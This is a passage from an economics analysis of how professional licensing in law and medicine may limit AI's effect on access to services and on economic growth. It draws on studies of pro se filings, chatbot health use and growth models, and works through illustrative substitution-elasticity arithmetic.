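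Health is the bigger use. OpenAI said in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health, and that about seven in ten of these conversations in the United States took place outside normal clinic hours. The count is plausible, although OpenAI has a product to promote. In a 2024 poll by KFF, a health research organisation, 17 percent of American adults said they used chatbots for health information at least once a month.

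Many of these people may not be getting good advice, even from a good model. Bean and colleagues (2026), in *Nature Medicine*, gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. Working alone, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 35 percent, and were no better than a control group using their usual methods, such as a search engine. Users left out details and misread the answers. The models dated from 2024, and later ones may be better at asking patients for details they have not mentioned.

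In 2025 American doctors described a man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide after consulting ChatGPT and spent three weeks in hospital with bromide poisoning. Case reports like this cannot show how often chatbots hurt people, and nobody keeps a matching record of patients who got to hospital in time because of a chatbot's advice.

### AI in filings by people without lawyers

Court records are the best evidence on legal self-service, because each filing is public and dated. In *The New Pro Se*, Cohen-Sasson (2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases. Plaintiffs representing themselves, known as *pro se* plaintiffs, brought 11.3 percent of cases before ChatGPT's release and 16.9 percent after it. Their share was still rising in mid-2025, when it reached 22.3 percent.

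Researchers can't directly observe who used AI, so they look for traces in the text. Cohen-Sasson scored complaints on three traits of AI prose: sentences of similar length, words that AI overuses, and a varied vocabulary. Some people write this way without AI, so Cohen-Sasson subtracted the share of pre-ChatGPT complaints that scored as high.

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, ran a commercial detector called Pangram on 200 federal complaints from each year. It flagged only one of the 800 filed from 2019 to 2022, so false alarms are rare. Stanford researchers looked at state courts, where most American lawsuits take place. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that they adjusted their detectors using filings in which judges had found invented citations, which almost certainly came from AI.

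| Study | Complaints tested | Share with signs of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen-Sasson | Federal civil rights and similar cases, by people without lawyers who did not use a court form | 13.9 percent above the earlier baseline, late 2022 to 2025 |
| Shah and Levy | Federal cases, with and without lawyers | 1 percent in 2023, 18 percent in early 2026 |
| Stanford HAI | Santa Clara County, California, by people without lawyers, leaving out debt cases | 19 percent in 2024, 72 percent in 2026 |

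The Santa Clara figures come from Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026), which reports that about a third of lawyers' complaints there also showed signs of AI.

Kalish gives the 18 percent figure as the share of filings by people without lawyers, but Shah and Levy's sample includes lawyers' complaints and underrepresents those from people without lawyers. The sample is also small, so the true figure for early 2026 could be anywhere from about 13 to 24 percent. Santa Clara, at the other extreme, is in Silicon Valley, where people probably took up AI early. One detector flagged between 10 and 98 percent of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The steep rise is more reliable than any estimate of the level.

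AI may not be the only reason more people are suing without lawyers. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* argues that the federal government has retreated from enforcing civil rights and consumer law, leaving individuals to sue for themselves. It reports that the Justice Department's civil rights division has lost 70 percent of its lawyers. The retreat could explain part of the rise in 2025, but the share of cases without lawyers had already jumped to 14.5 percent in the 2024 fiscal year, before the division lost those lawyers.

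### Do these filers do any better?

Complaints by people without lawyers look more professional when they show signs of AI. Cohen-Sasson found that these complaints cite 37 percent more law per thousand words than the others. Yet judges dismissed 61.1 percent of them, against 53.6 percent of the others, and more of them ended before the defendant answered. They were no more likely to win. AI may make weak claims look stronger than they are, or encourage people with weak claims to sue. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that there appears to be no research on whether people without lawyers can judge the quality of AI's legal writing.

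Before AI, from 1998 to 2017, plaintiffs without lawyers lost 96 percent of the time, according to a study cited in ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Shah and Levy found that the mix of outcomes has barely changed, while the number of cases has roughly doubled. Settlements in the first six months of a case rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Most plaintiffs who settle presumably get something, so about 500 more people a quarter may be getting something from a lawsuit, even though each one's chances are no better.

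The new self-represented plaintiffs mostly do not seem to be former clients of lawyers. Lawyers filed about as many federal cases as before, and self-represented filings grew in areas such as civil rights and consumer credit, not patents or securities fraud. The new plaintiffs are also not mainly the very poor. Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3 to 35.9 percent. For now, self-representation in federal court has widened access without taking much income from lawyers.

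### The cost to courts and opponents

Each extra filing takes up somebody's time. In Shah and Levy's data, a case without a lawyer now has about 23 docket entries (such as filings and orders) in its first six months, up from 17. The number of cases has also grown, so total entries per court have risen by 158 percent. Courts have not slowed down yet, but they cannot add judges without an act of Congress.

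In October 2026 a judge on British Columbia's appeal court warned that courts "cannot provide an unlimited audience" to AI filings (Mach, *Courts ‘cannot provide an unlimited audience’ to AI filings*, 2026). Damien Charlotin's count of court decisions on AI errors had passed 1,200 by April (OPB, *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system*, 2026). He was adding four or five a day then, so the total is probably above 2,000 by now. People without lawyers are the least able to catch these errors because they lack the commercial databases that lawyers use (*Who Checks the Citations?*, 2026).

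Self-service can also increase the demand for lawyers, at least among the people who get sued. *A surge of AI-generated lawsuits is causing servicers pain* (Lee, 2026) describes a wave of suits against companies that collect mortgage payments, with invented citations and arguments that courts have already rejected. If three of the six extra entries in a case each need two hours of the other side's lawyer at $300 an hour, the opponent's bill rises by $1,800, which goes to a licensed professional.

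### Measuring what the licence does

No data yet separate the effect of licensing on these gains from other factors. Rates, profits and hiring also depend on the business cycle, insurers' fee schedules and how many firms a client can choose from. Comparisons with unlicensed industries have the same problem. Profit at WPP, an advertising group, fell by more than a third in the first half of 2025, while its rival Publicis kept growing, largely by winning clients from WPP.

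The most useful measure would be the gap between price and cost for the same task in states with strict and loose rules, before and after AI. Suppose a simple divorce costs a firm $900 to handle and sells for $1,000 in both kinds of state, and AI then cuts the cost to $400. If the price drops to $800 in the strict state and $500 in the loose one, the gap grows to $400 in the strict state but stays at $100 in the loose one. The $300 difference would be the best available estimate of what the strict rules let professionals keep. The cost would have to include software, insurance and fair pay for the remaining human hours.

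Economists could do this soonest for medicine, because insurance claims record prices. The study of children's check-ups and nurse practitioners relied on such claims. But claims show what insurers paid, not what the care cost to provide. Law has no such records for ordinary clients, and few states have rules loose enough to compare. Arizona has opened law firm ownership to outsiders but has not loosened its rules on legal advice, so it could show only how outside ownership affects prices. In Utah, Doctronic charges $4 to renew a prescription, but economists would also need it to disclose what a renewal costs it, including paying the doctors who check the software's work.

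## How much could licensing delay AI's effect on the whole economy?

Licensing would probably delay AI's effect on total output by anywhere from a few months to two years while AI is making the economy moderately richer, and by much longer once AI has made most other work very cheap. Hardly any forecasts estimate this delay. Some leave licensing out, and others mention it as one of several reasons to expect slow change.

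### How forecasters treat regulation

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) makes an early case for very fast growth. Erdil and Besiroglu both worked at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI. They define explosive growth as world output rising by more than 30 percent in a year, and give it about even odds of happening by 2100. Their main reason is that companies could build AI workers as fast as investment allows, then invest the extra output in building more.

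"Explosive Growth from AI Automation: A Review of the Arguments" (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) considers regulation as one of nine objections to the idea that AI could cause explosive economic growth. Erdil and Besiroglu describe rules that require human supervision in courtrooms and hospitals as an "artificial bottleneck", but they think regulation is unlikely to block explosive growth. They argue that governments would have a huge incentive to relax the rules, and that bans would become harder to enforce as training AI got cheaper. They also point out that smugglers defeated England's ban on the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the Industrial Revolution.

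That history is good evidence about bans on building AI, which need cooperation between countries. It is less relevant to licensing, because a state such as Ohio can stop its pharmacies from filling an AI's prescriptions without help from abroad.

Epoch AI later built a model in which investment buys computing power, computing power automates tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, on the model's default settings, growth may exceed 20 percent a year once AI can do 30 percent of tasks. They consider the default path far too aggressive because it has the economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, and Epoch AI does not treat the model's output as a forecast. When they also assumed that companies capture little of the value of their research, investors are nervous, and displaced workers never move to other tasks,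 growth was still 12 percent when AI could do 40 percent of tasks.

The model in *GATE* (2025) does not include licensing as an obstacle to automation, though the technical paper mentions rules against automating lawyers and judges as something a later release might add.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI's effects to take decades, because inventing AI methods, turning them into products and getting organisations to change how they work all take time. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, until owners redesigned their buildings around production lines. In high-stakes work, Narayanan and Kapoor add, safety concerns limit how fast AI is adopted, and regulation often enforces those limits. They don't estimate how many years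 regulation adds.

*AI Won't Automatically Make Legal Services Cheaper* (Curl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) identifies three bottlenecks in law. The first is the rules on unauthorized practice and firm ownership. The second is that opponents in a lawsuit respond to cheaper legal work by producing more of it, as they did when documents went digital. The third is the speed at which judges and lawyers can read and decide. If the paper is right, removing licensing requirements would release only part of the gain from AI.

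Licensing plays no part in the economist Daron Acemoglu's low forecast. *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) multiplies the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks, and estimates a productivity gain of no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*, Acemoglu now puts the gain at about 0.55 percent, with 5 percent of tasks profitably automated. If a quarter of the affected tasks were reserved for licensed professionals and AI stayed out of them completely, the gain would fall from 0.66 to about 0.5 percent, a difference too small to detect in national statistics.

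Acemoglu's inputs are probably too pessimistic. According to the blog post *AI Economics* (2026), they come from experiments in 2022 and 2023 in which AI made people 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast. Anthropic's records of how people used its Claude models in late 2025 suggest speedups of 9 to 12 times, which would add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or 0.7 to 1.2 points after adjustments. Those records cover only what people already do with Claude, so the estimate leaves out an unknown amount of use that licensing prevents. In *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026), Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues found that AI's effect on American productivity was still small in mid-2026.

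*A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026) argues that growth could speed up, but that the large gains won't come until machines do the vast majority of the "weak links" described earlier. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti 2026) turns this argument into a model. In that model, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075 if AI continues the pattern of past automation. If machines everywhere instead improve as fast as computers have, growth accelerates until incomes become infinite by about 2060.

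They also tried a version in which people always do 3 percent of tasks. This makes no visible difference for 75 years on the slower path, but it prevents the explosion on the faster one. Their examples of work that may stay too hard for machines for decades include running a kindergarten class and rewiring a house. A law that kept machines from doing a task could have the same effect, and most of the United States already requires a licence for those two jobs.

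Forecasters disagree mostly about how many weak links will remain, and for how long. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) attributes most of the dispute between economists and AI optimists to this question. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a reply to a talk by Jones, Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does, and so predicts growth of at least 30 percent by 2040, compared with 13 percent in Jones's fastest scenario.

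Studies of individual tasks come closest to measuring licensing's effect. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) used an AI model to score each task twice, first for what AI could do with no barriers and then for what a typical employer could let it do given cost, licensing, liability and privacy rules. The second score combines all those barriers, so licensing's share is unknown. *Bounded by Risk, Not Capability* (2026) builds risk into an index of how easily AI could replace each occupation, but warns against using the index to predict unemployment or wages across the economy.

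Conversable Economist's *AI and future growth* (2026) describes the OECD's 2026 estimates for slow, medium and fast adoption. Licensing would be one of many reasons for slow adoption.

Expert surveys often deliberately exclude delays in adoption, such as those licensing might cause. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues asked more than 2,700 AI researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people. They told respondents to think of "feasibility, not adoption", and to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

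### What happens if the law reserves a tenth of the work

The forecasts don't include a figure, so simple arithmetic is the best way to see how large the effect could be. The calculation below is an illustration, not a forecast.

Let a be the share of the economy's work, measured by what people pay for it today, that stays at today's productivity because the law reserves it. All other work becomes x times as productive. The result depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one kind of work can replace another. At an elasticity of 0.5 they replace each other poorly, as when extra software cannot make up for a missing surgeon. Total output, compared with today's, is then:

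output = 1 / (a + (1 − a)/x)

The same rule applies to a journey. Imagine a trip that takes 10 hours, 1 on foot and 9 by car. If the car goes twice as fast, the trip takes 5.5 hours, which makes it 1.82 times as fast overall. Even if the car were infinitely fast, the walk would still take an hour, so the trip could never be more than 10 times as fast.

| Productivity of other work (x) | Nothing reserved | 2 percent reserved | 10 percent reserved | 20 percent reserved |
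|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times today's | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.09 | 1.08 |
| 2 times | 2.00 | 1.96 | 1.82 | 1.67 |
| 10 times | 10 | 8.5 | 5.3 | 3.6 |
| 100 times | 100 | 34 | 9.2 | 4.8 |
| No limit | No limit | 50 | 10 | 5 |

If licensing keeps AI from speeding up a tenth of the economy, and AI makes all other work 10 percent more productive, the whole economy gains about 9 percent instead of 10. If the other work becomes twice as productive, the gain is 82 percent instead of 100. If it becomes 100 times as productive, the economy grows to about 9 times its current size instead of 100 times, because almost all time and money then go to the work that never got faster.

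The 2 percent column covers a rule that lets AI do the work but requires a licence-holder to review it. If the review takes a fifth of the time the whole job takes now, the reserved share falls from 10 percent to 2 percent, and the ceiling on output rises from 10 to 50 times current output. As with a single lawyer's output, the limit depends largely on how long the required review takes. If all reserved work were like the earlier legal example, where 3 hours of a 10-hour matter stayed with the lawyer, the ceiling would be about 33 times current output.

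### When tasks substitute easily

The ceiling exists only if the reserved work is hard to replace. For any elasticity σ other than 1, the formula becomes:

output = [a + (1 − a)x^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

At an elasticity of exactly 1, output is x^(1−a). The table keeps a at 10 percent.

| Elasticity | x = 2 | x = 10 | x = 100 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3, as in Jones and Tonetti | 1.73 | 2.6 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
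| 0.5 | 1.82 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| About 0.6, the default in *GATE* | 1.84 | 6.3 | 19 | 35 |
| 1 | 1.87 | 7.9 | 63 | None |
| 2 | 1.88 | 8.7 | 83 | None |

If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 2, reserving a tenth of the work for people never stops growth and reduces output by at most about a fifth, however good AI becomes. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) uses 2 as its starting value and tries values from 0.8 to 3. At 0.3, the same rule would stop the economy from ever reaching three times its present size.

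For the whole economy, an elasticity of substitution between tasks below 1 is more plausible. Jones and Tonetti note that at 1 or above, infinite productivity in a single task would be enough to make total output infinite. Erdil and Besiroglu, who are much more optimistic about growth, also use values below 1, citing estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for how well machines replace labour. But some of the work reserved for licensed professionals is easier to replace than the rest. An emergency operation has no substitute, while a tenant with a simple lease might do nearly as well with a free form as with a lawyer.

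The values in the x = 2 column range only from 1.73 to 1.88, so people who disagree strongly about elasticity can still agree that licensing would reduce the gain only modestly until AI has at least doubled productivity elsewhere.

### How much of the economy is reserved?

About 21.6 percent of American workers hold a licence. If they earn the 15 percent premium that Kleiner and Soltas estimated, they receive about 24 percent of all wages. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, so licence-holders' pay comes to roughly 16 percent of GDP.

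The 16 percent figure is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because licence-holders spend much of their time on work that anyone may do, such as a nurse ordering supplies or a lawyer looking for clients. Some people with a licence also don't use it in their present job. Two things point to a higher figure. Licence-holders tend to have more schooling, so their average pay is further above other workers' than a comparison of similar people suggests. And licensing is only one of the legal devices that Rinehart lists for keeping people in a job, so some work done without a licence is reserved in practice too. Eight percent seems a sensible middle figure, but it is a guess.

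About 8.5 million American licence-holders work in legal occupations or as healthcare practitioners and technicians, roughly 5 percent of all workers. Healthcare practitioners earn about one and a half times the average wage and legal workers about twice, so their combined pay is around 5.5 percent of GDP. The fees that listed American companies pay their auditors add less than a tenth of 1 percent of GDP.

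With an elasticity of 0.5, these shares give the following results.

| What stays at today's productivity | Share of GDP | x = 2 | x = 10 | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All work by all licence-holders | 16 percent | 1.72 | 4.1 | 6 |
| Half of that work | 8 percent | 1.85 | 5.8 | 12.5 |
| All work by licence-holders in law and healthcare | 5.5 percent | 1.90 | 6.7 | 18 |
| Only the checking in law and healthcare (a fifth) | 1.1 percent | 1.98 | 9.1 | 91 |

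Comparing countries doesn't improve these estimates. Hartley and Kleiner found that output per person tends to be lower in countries that license more of their workers, but poor government could cause both.

The formula also gives the loss as a delay. With the 8 percent figure, if productivity in all other work grows 7 percent a year, the economy doubles about 16 months later because of the reserved work. It reaches five times its present size about 6 years late and ten times about 23 years late, and it never reaches thirteen times. If productivity in other work grows 30 percent a year, the three delays shrink to 4 months, 20 months and 6 years.

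Even 7 percent would be extraordinary, because labour productivity in the G7 grew 0.6 percent a year from 2014 to 2023, according to Conversable Economist. At ordinary rates of growth, the economy would not come near the ceiling in the lifetime of anyone alive today.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

AI reaches desk work first, and a lot of professional work is desk work. Jones and Tonetti put cognitive work at about a third of GDP and consider what would happen if machines did all of it with infinite productivity. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, output would rise by 50 percent. If licensing kept 8 percentage points of GDP out of that third reserved for people, output would rise by only 34 percent, a gain about a third smaller.

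That estimate is too high, because many licence-holders work with their hands and those who do desk work can already use AI under supervision. But it is the best reason to think that the early economic cost of licensing could be larger than licensed work's share of the economy suggests.

The formula also assumes that nobody changes jobs, whereas Erdil and Besiroglu let workers move freely. If machines do 90 percent of tasks for free, everyone can work on the remaining tenth. Each of those tasks then gets ten times as many people, and output rises 100-fold instead of 10-fold. Early on, when other work is twice as productive, moving people raises output only from 1.82 to 1.84 times today's level.

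Entry rules would prevent most of that movement into the licensed professions. A marketing manager who loses a job to AI cannot practise medicine the next year, and cheaper software does not lead medical schools to add places.

When people use AI to do reserved work for themselves, the reserved share falls without any change in the law. If they did half of the reserved 8 percent this way, the ceiling would rise from 12.5 to 25. GDP would be a poor measure of this gain, because a free answer that replaces a $300 consultation lowers measured output while leaving the user better off. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to make simple legal work such as drafting a will cheaper, but warn that lawsuits over unauthorized practice could take away chatbots' legal help.

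The law may also change under pressure, which would grow as other work becomes cheaper and reserved work takes a larger share of spending. With 8 percent reserved today, the formula implies that this share would be about 15 percent when other work is twice as productive, and about 47 percent when it is ten times as productive. Voters and employers would probably not accept spending nearly half their income on services that software could provide for much less. They might accept 15 percent for a long time, since Americans already spend more than that share of GDP on healthcare.

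Legislators are loosening some rules on AI and tightening others. American states are considering more than 250 bills that affect AI, according to Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania. Utah has allowed AI to prescribe some drugs, while California has prohibited insurers from using AI to deny coverage. A bill in Congress, the AMERICA DRIVES Act, would override state laws requiring a human driver in automated trucks that cross state lines, according to the Montreal AI Ethics Institute. If Congress can override state laws for trucking, it can do so for some professional work. But the barriers to telemedicine and nurse practitioners lasted from several years to several decades, so licensing rules could easily still be in force when AI is good enough to make them costly to the economy.

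A country with looser rules, such as England, could adopt AI services first. A foreign AI service could advise an American over the internet, but an American pharmacy would not fill its prescriptions. Americans would benefit mainly from a record of how often the service made mistakes, which an American regulator could use.

Finally, the formula counts harmful prescriptions as output, the same as good ones. Where a licence rule prevents serious mistakes, it does less economic harm than these figures suggest, and it could be a net benefit while AI is unreliable.

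### AI research needs no licence

Some of the most important work for economic growth requires no professional licence, including AI research, software development, chip design and much of manufacturing. If AI speeds up AI research, the timing of the economic change will depend on laboratories and computing power rather than on professional bodies.

In Jones and Tonetti's model, automation produces new ideas, which lead to more automation. The direct effect of automating software would be small because software is only about 2 percent of GDP. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, even infinite productivity in software would raise output by only about 2 percent. A large effect would have to come through faster research.

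Narayanan (2026) says in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the slow-diffusion view holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that builds better AI. Narayanan takes that possibility seriously but denies that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

The argument from AI research is right about when fast growth would begin. With 8 percent of the economy reserved for licensed professionals, output could still grow twelvefold. If productivity in other work began to rise by 30 percent a year, the whole economy would at first grow by about 28 percent a year. A forecaster who only wants to know the starting date can reasonably leave licensing out.

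Licensing could affect who benefits from AI, and when, more than it affects total output. AI might work out how to adjust a heart patient's drugs far better than doctors do now, but the patient would benefit only when a doctor had time to act on it. A tenant facing eviction next month needs somebody who may lawfully help. Legal services make up only a little over 1 percent of American GDP, so a ten-year delay there would barely change a growth forecast, even though it would hold back most of the help that tenant wanted from AI.

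Faster growth elsewhere would not fix this by itself. People in a much richer economy would want more healthcare, but while the number of doctors stayed capped, much of the extra spending would go to higher fees.
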